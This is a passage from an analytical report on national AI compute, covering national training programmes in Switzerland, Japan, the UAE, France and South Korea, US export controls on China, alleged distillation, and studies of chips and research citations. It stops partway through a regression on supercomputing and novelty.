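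How a developer uses its chips matters as much as how many it has. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, after giving research a larger share in 2024. The research half includes experiments and failed runs. Epoch estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so total holdings only loosely limit any single run of that size.

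Differences in how developers allocate compute can offset a very large gap in how many chips they have. A developer with ten times the chips of another might devote half of them to research, while the smaller one devotes 90%. The larger developer would then have about 5.6 times as much research compute. If it used a tenth of that on its flagship training run and the smaller one used half of its own, the two runs would be almost the same size. ByteDance and DeepSeek may differ in this way, since ByteDance needs chips to run Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, but neither company publishes its allocation.

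How compute is split between research and serving users may distort comparisons between countries less than comparisons between developers. 虎嗅网 reports that more than half of China's compute serves users, which is close to OpenAI's share. If American developers overall split their compute as OpenAI does, the ratio of research compute between the two countries is about the same as the ratio of total compute.

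National compute totals could predict frontier capability better if the leading developers come to use more of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working compute at the end of 2025, and that both were growing faster than the industry. In its illustration, a combined share of 20% doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. The American total would then consist largely of chips controlled by the two companies, so it would be a much closer measure of what they can train.

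## National programmes that built or bought compute

Case histories of what happens when a country acquires chips include details that comparisons across countries mostly lack, such as who used the machines, what they trained and how long it took.

Governments have a strong motive to build or buy their own compute, because they can lose access to foreign models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that dependence on foreign models has become a security risk, but that few states could train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

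Switzerland, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, France and South Korea have all built or bought compute and disclosed enough about it to study. They are not a representative sample, because analysts tend to notice a country when it has an impressive machine or model. Saudi Arabia, for example, has so far produced mainly announcements, including the $80 billion of AI investment deals that CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes. Cases chosen this way can't show how much capability an extra 10,000 chips adds on average. But a single country with plenty of usable chips and no strong model is enough to refute the idea that chips are sufficient, and a detailed history can show what else the country was short of.

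### Switzerland's shared supercomputer

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes one national effort in unusual detail. Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with about the rated speed of an H100. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, used it to train the language model Apertus, which they released in September 2025, about 20 months after Alps began operating in early 2024. Alps also runs weather forecasts, climate models and other scientific simulations.

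Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) trained the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The run used just over six million chip-hours, so the chips achieved a little under 30% of their rated speed. It lasted about three months, though the whole machine could have finished the work in just over three weeks at the same speed per chip.

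Much of the difficulty came from training on a scientific supercomputer, which was not designed for it. A commercial training cluster usually has identical machines that all do one kind of work. On Alps, other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, which slowed training. A faulty interaction between the operating system and the chips' driver software kept crashing machines. Some problems appeared only at scale. For example, one program used in reinforcement learning assigned network ports at random, and the chance of a clash rose from 0.6% in small runs to 78% on 1,024 chips. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling. Coles and colleagues eventually got the system to scale to 4,096 chips with about 80% efficiency, an improvement that a count of H100-equivalents would not reflect.

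A shortage of compute cannot be the main reason that Apertus is weaker than the best open-weight models. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, cite DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, less than half of what Apertus used. V3 came out nine months before Apertus and is a much stronger general model.

Some of that difference is deliberate. The Swiss team used only openly available data, left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and devoted about 40% of the text to languages other than English. Some of it also comes from the models' designs. V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token and is therefore cheaper to train at large sizes. Apertus uses all of its parameters for every token, and Coles and colleagues were still evaluating mixture of experts for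 Alps in 2026.

The team released a second version in October 2026. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained the existing 70-billion-parameter model on another two trillion tokens, about 13% of the original amount. They report gains on nearly every benchmark, but acknowledge that fully open models, whose developers publish their data and code as well as the parameters, still trail open-weight ones.

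### Japan's public machines

Prabhakar and colleagues divide a country's compute into scientific supercomputers, private company clusters and commercial cloud regions. They warn that a supercomputer's published ranking does not show whether it is suitable for training models or whether outsiders may use it.

Japan's Fugaku, ranked the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, shows why the standard ranking is a poor guide to AI training speed. The ranking measures arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. Fugaku reaches 442 petaflops on that test, slightly more than the 434 of Switzerland's Alps. But developers train AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and at 16 bits Alps has about five times Fugaku's rated speed. Fugaku has only general-purpose processors and no AI chips.

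Japan also has a public machine well suited to AI, ABCI 3.0, which opened to users in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. If one team had the whole machine for 100 days and matched the efficiency of Switzerland's Apertus training run, it could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the compute used for Apertus. Yet Japan apparently produced no notable model in 2025.

One reason is that a public research machine has many users, each with a small share. Another is that Japanese teams have often chosen to adapt foreign models. Researchers in Tokyo, for example, used ABCI to build Swallow, a family of models based largely on Meta's Llama and trained further in Japanese. This is a sensible way to get a good Japanese-language model from a limited allocation, but Meta supplied most of the compute used to train the models.

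### Chips hosted in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has far more ambitious plans, and its high place in some rankings comes almost entirely from sites that did not yet exist. In May 2025 it broke ground on the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Emirati firm G42 leads the project with American partners. Nagraj reported in December 2026 that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts, were complete (*UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026).

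Depending on the type of chip, 200 megawatts can power between 140,000 and 210,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 to 20 times as many as Alps has. But the campus is not a national machine like Alps, because OpenAI and Oracle are to operate its first cluster, Stargate UAE. CNAS describes an agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft gave a fifth of them to G42 and the rest to American companies. If the same split applied to the first two buildings, Emirati developers would have between 28,000 and 42,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly three to four times as many as Alps has, but less than half of DeepSeek's projected total.

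Leaders of the UAE data centre project talk mostly about using and selling AI. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects the finished cluster to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive sees AI services as a possible export business. Neither aim requires the UAE to train its own frontier model.

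Hosting could still bring political influence. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. The Emirates' experience so far suggests the opposite. To get the chips, the country agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. It has also taken on a military risk, as Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres there in March 2026. Officials have since considered spreading the rest of the campus over several sites and putting parts of it underground.

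American policy may limit how much a country gains from hosting chips. CNAS recommends that the United States supply its partners with compute below the level needed for frontier training, and keep that training at home and among its closest allies. Counting chips by location would credit the Emirates with all the capacity hosted there, including the part that Emirati developers can't use.

### Falcon and K2

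The Emirates' own models were trained on compute in other countries or on much smaller clusters. For Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, from Amazon's cloud. A count of chips in the Emirates would not include these. The institute trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 60% of the compute that Apertus used two years later.

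The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi. According to GCC Research, the university and its partners trained an early version, K2-65B, on 480 A100s, using about a twelfth of the compute that Apertus took. In May 2025 the university founded a laboratory, the Institute of Foundation Models, with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Four months later, MBZUAI (2025) announced K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so much of its capability came from Chinese training compute.

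That changed in December 2025, when the institute released a base model it had trained from scratch. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and approached Qwen3-235B. Alibaba had released those models about 15 and seven months earlier, so K2-V2 was roughly seven to 15 months behind Alibaba, which was itself behind the American frontier. Because these are the developer's own comparisons, the true lag may be longer.

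The next generation, K2 Horizon, followed in September 2026. MBZUAI (2026) describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the largest model a score of 31 on its index, compared with a median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size, which is a good result for a laboratory less than 18 months old. The university released all of these models before the first two campus buildings were complete, so the campus did not contribute to them.

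### France and South Korea

In France, the developer came before the large data centres, most of which have yet to be built. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023. Five months later, Mistral released its first model, which matched the much larger Falcon-180B.

Mistral has remained small by American standards. It reported training Large 3, its flagship model of December 2025, on 3,000 H200s, less than a third as many chips as Alps has. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, much of it in the Nordic countries, according to Europe 2031. Europe 2031 also forecasts that the continent will have almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37% of it, or nearly eight gigawatts, in France. If this capacity arrives and Mistral can use much of it, France will provide a rare before-and-after test of how much more an experienced developer can do with more compute.

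In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. Its parameter count is a poor guide to its capability. Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion, on the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) calls Mistral Europe's best answer to the American and Chinese companies, but this doesn't show how far Mistral is from the frontier.

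South Korea also relied on existing companies. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to build national foundation models. The programme offers support with chips, data and recruitment, and drops the weakest teams at regular reviews. Its target is 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, which could mean a small or large lag depending on the benchmark.

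LG developed four of the five notable models that South Korea produced in 2025, and it had been training its own models since 2021, so the programme should not be credited with all five. A better test would be whether the teams it supported improved faster than similar Korean developers outside it, although this comparison would also be biased because the ministry chose teams it expected to do well.

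| Country | Compute | Who could use it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s, from early 2024 | Scientists in many fields | Apertus, September 2025 |
| Japan | 6,128 H200s, from January 2025 | Many research groups and firms | Adapted foreign models, none notable in 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 4,096 A100s, rented from Amazon | Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-180B, September 2023 |
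| United Arab Emirates | 200-megawatt campus buildings, December 2026 | Probably American firms for the most part | None yet |
| France | 3,000 H200s for one model | Mistral | Large 3, December 2025 |
| South Korea | Company clusters, with state support from August 2025 | Selected company-led teams | Five notable models in 2025 |

### Explaining the distance from the frontier

None of the five countries has a model at the frontier, and too little compute is enough to explain why. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 160 times as many as Alps contains. Under the delay formula used earlier, with efficiency growing sixfold a year, a 160-fold gap means a delay of about 19 months, even if both sides use equally good methods and the same share of their chips. This fits the claim that compute is necessary for frontier capability.

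Compute explains much less of the difference among developers outside the frontier. DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours than the Swiss and got a better model, and Mistral matched Falcon with a far smaller one. Experience in training large models is a more likely explanation than the number of researchers, since Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI. Few of them have probably run a training job on thousands of chips, whereas Mistral's founders had worked at companies that did so routinely. MBZUAI's offices in Paris and Silicon Valley suggest that it saw a need to recruit where people with this experience already work.

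A lack of revenue matters more over time than at the start. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a programme with a fixed budget that can pay for a tenth of a frontier training run today could pay for between a fortieth and a 120th of one in two years. The Swiss programme extended an existing model instead of training a larger one, as one would expect without sales to pay for the next step. By contrast, Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. Korea's large companies can at least draw on income from their other businesses.

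Money was probably not the main constraint on the Emirates. The country had sought large numbers of advanced chips for years, but the United States did not approve mass purchases until July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by ServerNews. The Emirates' slow progress before then is therefore weak evidence about what a rich country could do with unrestricted access.

Lack of time is the hardest explanation to rule out, because several of the machines are new. If other countries took as long as Switzerland, a model trained from scratch on ABCI 3.0 would appear around September 2026, so its absence from a list for 2025 means little. A model from the first Abu Dhabi buildings would follow around August 2028. An experienced team could be much quicker, since MBZUAI's institute released its own base model seven months after the institute was founded. But lack of time cannot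 explain Fugaku's case, because it opened fully to researchers in 2021. Its main handicap is its type of processor.

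## Export controls on China as a natural experiment

American export controls offer a way to separate the effect of chips from the effects of wealth and existing technology companies. In October 2022 the US government began restricting China's supply of AI chips for national security reasons, not because Chinese researchers or companies had changed. Social scientists call this a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor while most others stay the same. If compute matters a great deal, the controls should have left China's models further behind than they would otherwise have been.

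### The controls since 2022

According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the first rule banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. But the rule covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned versions. The US government closed this loophole in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20, and the government halted its sales to China in April 2025. It allowed them again later that year, but Beijing refused the imports, a refusal McGuire considers a negotiating tactic. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve exports to China of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power.

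Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

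Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) also reports. That many H100s could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months. The rule therefore leaves enough compute to train a good 2024 model but not a 2026 flagship. It restricts serving users less than training, because the limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, and a company can serve users from many unlinked sites.

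| Date | Change in American controls | China's lag around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the A100 and anything better | No index yet |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800 | 14 months in May 2024, the longest on Epoch's index |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | About 4 months in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales, later reversed | 7 months on average, 2023–25 |
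| December 2025 | Approval of the H200 | 8 months in May 2026 (CAISI), 3–7 months in July (Kimi K3) |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | Forecasts of up to 9 months |

### Whether the lag grew

The 14-month lag of May 2024 measures how long Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the first export control rule, so the controls cannot explain its initial lead, though they may have slowed Chinese developers in catching up. By January 2025 the lag had fallen to about four months, and estimates since then have ranged from roughly three to eight months without a clear trend.

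Percentage measures show a much steeper improvement. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap averaged 10–15% over the year before May 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and China Daily put it at about 3% in October. A percentage gap can shrink even when the trailing country isn't catching up. Suppose an American model improves from 90% to 97% on a test while a Chinese one improves from 81% to 94%. The Chinese model's score goes from 10% lower to 3% lower, but it still fails about twice as many tasks as the American one.

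Two findings from 2026 differ on how far China trails in cybersecurity. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% in the British and American governments' July test, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. In September, an American developer found that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee cite this finding in a joint report of November 2026 and conclude that China no longer trails by a safe six months in this field. However, the lag in their example is still close to six months, since Zhipu matched Mythos Preview five months after that model's launch and more than six months after Anthropic's staff began using it.

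News reports in autumn 2026 disagreed about whether China was catching up. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. By late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described a simultaneous clampdown on chips and distillation, and Ahmed warned of a nine-month lag. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. It also reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

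Both sets of reports can be right, because they concern different models. The optimistic reports describe models that Chinese developers had already trained with the chips and data available up to the summer. The November warnings concern models that nobody outside the companies has tested. If Moonshot were China's only developer, doubling the interval between its releases would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six, adding about three months to China's average lag. In practice, releases from other Chinese developers would offset some of that increase.

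The rental rule cannot have had much effect by then, because data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. One of The Business Times' anonymous sources attributed part of GLM-5.5's delay to American companies' defences against distillation, and saw the new rule as a threat of further delay.

Four years of controls have not produced a lasting increase in the measured lag. The compute gap seems to have widened over the same period, since the American share of newly acquired compute has risen. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the claim that the compute ratio determines the lag.

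### What DeepSeek spent

The $5.6 million training cost of DeepSeek-V3, the best-known evidence that chips matter less than people thought, covers only the final training run. It is the run's 2.8 million chip-hours multiplied by a rental price of about $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek owned.

The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. The larger figure makes sense only as an estimate of what DeepSeek spent on its whole operation, because a run that used 2,048 chips for eight weeks would cost far less. An experienced developer that already has a good training recipe could train a model like V3 for several million dollars. A country that wants a developer capable of finding such a recipe should expect to pay far more, because most of the experiments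 fail and each one needs chips.

The timing of DeepSeek's chip purchases further weakens its value as evidence about the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule had failed to cover, and according to the AI Futures Project it had bought a large number of chips just before the restrictions took hold. RAND credits the flaw in the first rule with enabling DeepSeek's rise. V3 and the reasoning model R1 therefore show what a good team could do with chips that the controls did not stop it from buying. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called its shortage of compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the V3.2 technical paper in December 2025. Its lag behind the frontier also seems to have grown, from about four months with R1 to eight with V4 Pro, though those figures come from different tests.

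### A delay still to come

The AI Futures Project thinks that compute decides the outcome and that the controls have not yet taken full effect. It estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and that the controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. Together, these estimates imply that Chinese companies got less than a sixth as much new compute. Older chips delay the effect of this gap. If developers use each generation for frontier training for about four years, as IFP found, the H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2023 will drop out of frontier use around 2027.

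Huawei probably can't replace them by then. The US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected it to make 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. McGuire assumes 800,000, double the top of the public range, and still finds that Huawei's chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is partly because Huawei's chips are slower. DeepSeek's researchers found that its Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, and Huawei's planned 2026 chips have a lower rated speed than the 910C.

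In his April 2026 testimony, Chan is more impressed by China's progress. He cites plans for 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and 500,000 chips from its rival Cambricon. Chinese chips took 41% of the domestic market in 2025, where Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. But that share would have risen when Nvidia's sales stopped even if Huawei's output had not grown. The planned 750,000 is also below the one to two million Huawei chips that McGuire assumes for 2026.

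A prediction of delayed effects is hard to test unless it comes with a date and a size. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, helps supply both. It estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with the withdrawal of H200 licences, would raise the American compute advantage in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. Under the delay formula used earlier, with efficiency growing sixfold a year, China's lag would grow from 6.7 months to 9.3. If Washington enforced the controls that strictly and the lag was still six months at the end of 2028, it would be hard to maintain that compute determines frontier capability.

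Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts a larger effect, arguing that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the remaining loopholes and stopping distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so stands to gain from such a policy. Under the delay formula, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of about 25 and a 24-month lead requires about 600, while Rhodium's widest projection is 17 to one in 2030. If efficiency grows only threefold a year, the required ratios fall to 12 and about 150, so Rhodium's projected ratio would be enough for the 12-month lead only. The 24-month figure therefore depends on something beyond the number of chips. Anthropic suggests a feedback loop in which more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods.

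### One good model or many users

In the RAND commentary that compares compute to factory equipment, Lennart Heim expects the controls to limit China's AI industry as a whole more than any single training run. He expects China to have fewer companies at the frontier, try fewer approaches and serve fewer users.

Recent company news partly supports him. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and not to regain its earlier pace until 2028. But Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, so the shortage seems to affect development as well as use. The popularity of Chinese models is poor evidence either way. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. But the model is open-weight, so anyone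 with chips can run it, and much of that work may have used compute outside China.

Heim also predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but on Epoch's index it did not. This suggests that a shortage of compute limits even a country's best model.

He also acknowledges that his argument has a limit, because as training runs grow, even a single one may need more chips than China can gather. He estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, about as many as Huawei was expected to finish in all of 2025.

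### Efficiency under scarcity

Chan gives scarcity itself some of the credit for China's progress. Chinese developers could not buy as much compute as their rivals, so they worked harder at using less. He describes several methods:

- DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the work of relating each token to the ones before it. In the standard design, a token at the end of a 100,000-token document has to be compared with all the others. If the model first picks out the 2,000 most relevant, it does a fiftieth of the comparisons, plus the cheaper work of choosing them.
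- Moonshot's hybrid linear attention replaces most of those comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, which saves both calculation and memory in texts of up to a million tokens.
- Moonshot also trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work with 4-bit parameters. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at 16 bits each but only half a terabyte at four.

Many Chinese models, like DeepSeek-V3, are also mixtures of experts.

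Most of these savings lower the cost of running a model rather than training it. They help training mainly through reinforcement learning, where the model generates a great many attempts. Users benefit through lower prices. Osmonbekov quotes a founder of a company that tracks business use of AI, who finds that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. However, low prices can also reflect thin profit margins.

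It is harder to show that scarcity caused the efficiency. Google researchers were building mixture-of-experts models years before the controls, and American developers also work on low-precision arithmetic. A large Chinese advantage in methods should have appeared in the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, but that comparison favoured OpenAI's largest models over DeepSeek's, although it is weak evidence on this point. Scarcity may well have pushed Chinese developers to find efficient methods sooner. But they publish many of these methods, and American companies can use them on far more chips, so the methods do little to close the gap.

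Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, the same month its larger model was due. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai will have made up for a good deal of missing compute with a better method.

### How much comes from distillation

The House committees' joint report finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It cites federal investigations into Chinese developers' use of proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. According to Osmonbekov, the FBI and two other federal agencies said in September that DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024, and that this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost as $5.6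 million. If V3 did learn from American models' answers, part of its real cost was what American companies spent on compute to train those models.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Chan supports stopping distillation but argues that it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and he points to Chinese research that American researchers recognise as original. Distillation also can't explain the new attention designs, because a model's answers do not reveal how its developers built it.

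The delay to GLM-5.5 is the closest thing to direct evidence. Its developer had reportedly relied on the outputs of American models, and it fell behind schedule as American defences against distillation improved. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched to distilling other models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, which it would hardly have done if distillation were of little value. But both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and one late model does not show how much of China's overall progress came from distillation. A fairer test will be whether Chinese models released in 2027, after a year of stronger defences, trail American models by much more than those released in 2026 did.

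### Why the experiment is impure

A clean experiment needs a comparison group, but no country with free access to chips is otherwise similar to China. Europe has had free access, and its best models are further from the frontier than China's, which shows only that the two differ in other ways. The alternative is to estimate what China would have had without the controls.

Two rough calculations suggest that China's lag would be two to four months shorter without the controls. The first uses the AI Futures Project's figure that Chinese companies would have got 1.6 times as much compute for the same money, which the delay formula converts to a lag about two months shorter. The second starts from McGuire's figure that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If China had kept a similar share of the world's compute, instead of about 10%, and the difference had come entirely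 from the American share, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be about 2.6 instead of 7.2, and the lag nearly four months shorter. That is probably too much, since American cloud companies now invest seven times as much in data centres as Chinese ones, and not only because of the controls. Both effects are also too small to stand out in estimates of the lag, which have ranged from three to eight months since early 2025.

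China's experience so far is a test of leaky export controls, because its supply of compute fell by less than the rules suggest. Companies stocked up before each restriction. According to RAND, news of the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked in July, and Chinese firms bought enough memory to last several years. Huawei used a front company to get its dies from TSMC. Smuggled and rented chips also made up part of the shortfall, and KIberblick cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

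The frontier also moved for reasons unrelated to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, and American companies began spending far more on chips. That would have widened the compute gap even without controls. It also meant that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with a frontier that was advancing faster, and that they had stronger models to distil.

The November 2026 rules could provide a sharper test, but they came in the same season as the crackdown on distillation, so either could be the cause if the lag grows in 2027. Comparing Chinese developers may help separate the two effects. A slowdown mainly at companies that rented their chips abroad would suggest that limited compute was the cause, while one that also affected companies with plenty of chips in China would suggest that the crackdown on distillation was.

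## Studies of compute, research output and talent

A country's AI capability also includes its research output and its pool of researchers, and compute may predict these differently than it predicts the country's best models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while a typical AI paper takes about four. Researchers studying output can also compare thousands of papers, rather than a few countries or developers.

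### Chips and citations

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025 from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language processing. They removed each paper's introduction and review of earlier work, where authors often describe other people's hardware, then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to find which chips each team had used. On hand-labelled papers, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 for finding both the type and the number of chips.

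In this study, a paper's capacity is the number of chips in its largest reported set multiplied by their rated speed. For example, four Nvidia A100s provide 4 × 312 = 1,248 trillion operations a second, which was the median capacity in 2025 and equals only about 1.2 H100s.

Chen and colleagues compared citations for 2,194 papers from 2020–2023, which were old enough to have collected some. They ranked each paper against others from the same year and topic, and controlled for conference, topic, team size and number of organisations. Ten times the capacity was associated with a rank 3.5 percentile points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding capacity to the model explained only 0.4% more of the variation in rank. When they grouped papers by field in a different way, the difference was just 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

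The effect looks larger in citation counts. Papers with ten times the capacity received 61% more citations on average, because a few papers receive very many citations and well-equipped teams write a disproportionate share of those papers. Of the top fifth of papers by capacity, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest. A country's total citations depend heavily on highly cited papers, so the 61% figure is more relevant to national comparisons. It still implies steeply diminishing returns, since spreading the same chips over ten papers would probably earn more citations than giving them all to one.

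These estimates could be too low or too high. The data show the same capacity for a team that ran eight chips for an hour as for one that ran them for three months, and this kind of noise usually makes a link look weaker. But well-equipped teams often have other advantages, which could make the estimates too high. When Chen and colleagues also controlled for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions' visibility, the rise in rank fell from 3.1 points to 2.7 among the papers with full data. Only 38.5% of all the papers stated both the type and number of their chips, although the kinds of organisation involved did little to predict which papers did.

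Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a similar pattern in 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences. The number of chips correlated only modestly with citations, while total rated speed correlated more strongly. They also surveyed authors and could compare the answers with the published figures for 140 papers. For 46% of those papers, the authors had used more chips than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out, and for 15% they had used fewer.

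### Countries with well-equipped papers

Chen and colleagues found that 30.4% of China's papers were in the top fifth by capacity for their year, the highest share of any country. If papers from every country were equally well equipped, each country's share would be about 20%. Canada, the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were also above 20%, while Israel, Spain and Switzerland were below it. China led with about a tenth of the world's compute, and Switzerland was below 20% despite its national supercomputer, Alps.

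National compute totals predict research output poorly because papers need so little compute. If all 13,921 papers had each needed the 2025 median capacity at the same time, they would have used about 17,000 H100s, less than 1% of China's estimated total. Access to compute within a country therefore matters more than the country's total.

The country figures are only descriptive, and China's lead may partly reflect the share of its papers with company authors and the topics its papers cover. Papers with a company author report 85% more capacity than others, and work on AI agents and programming models uses more than work on grammar or sentiment. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country. A team that queries a commercial model over the internet relies on the provider's chips and may report none of its own, so countries where this is common would look less well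 equipped than they are.

### Supercomputers and new ideas

Citations measure attention more than originality. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) tested whether computing is associated with new ideas, using papers from all fields of science in the most-cited 1% for their field and year. They counted a paper as novel if it introduced a word that at least five later papers reused within five years. They identified AI papers from 203 keywords and supercomputer use from acknowledgements that thanked computing centres.

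Their main regression covers 182,306 papers and has the form

chance of a new word = Φ(constant + 0.181 × AI + 0.120 × supercomputer + 0.277 × both + controls)

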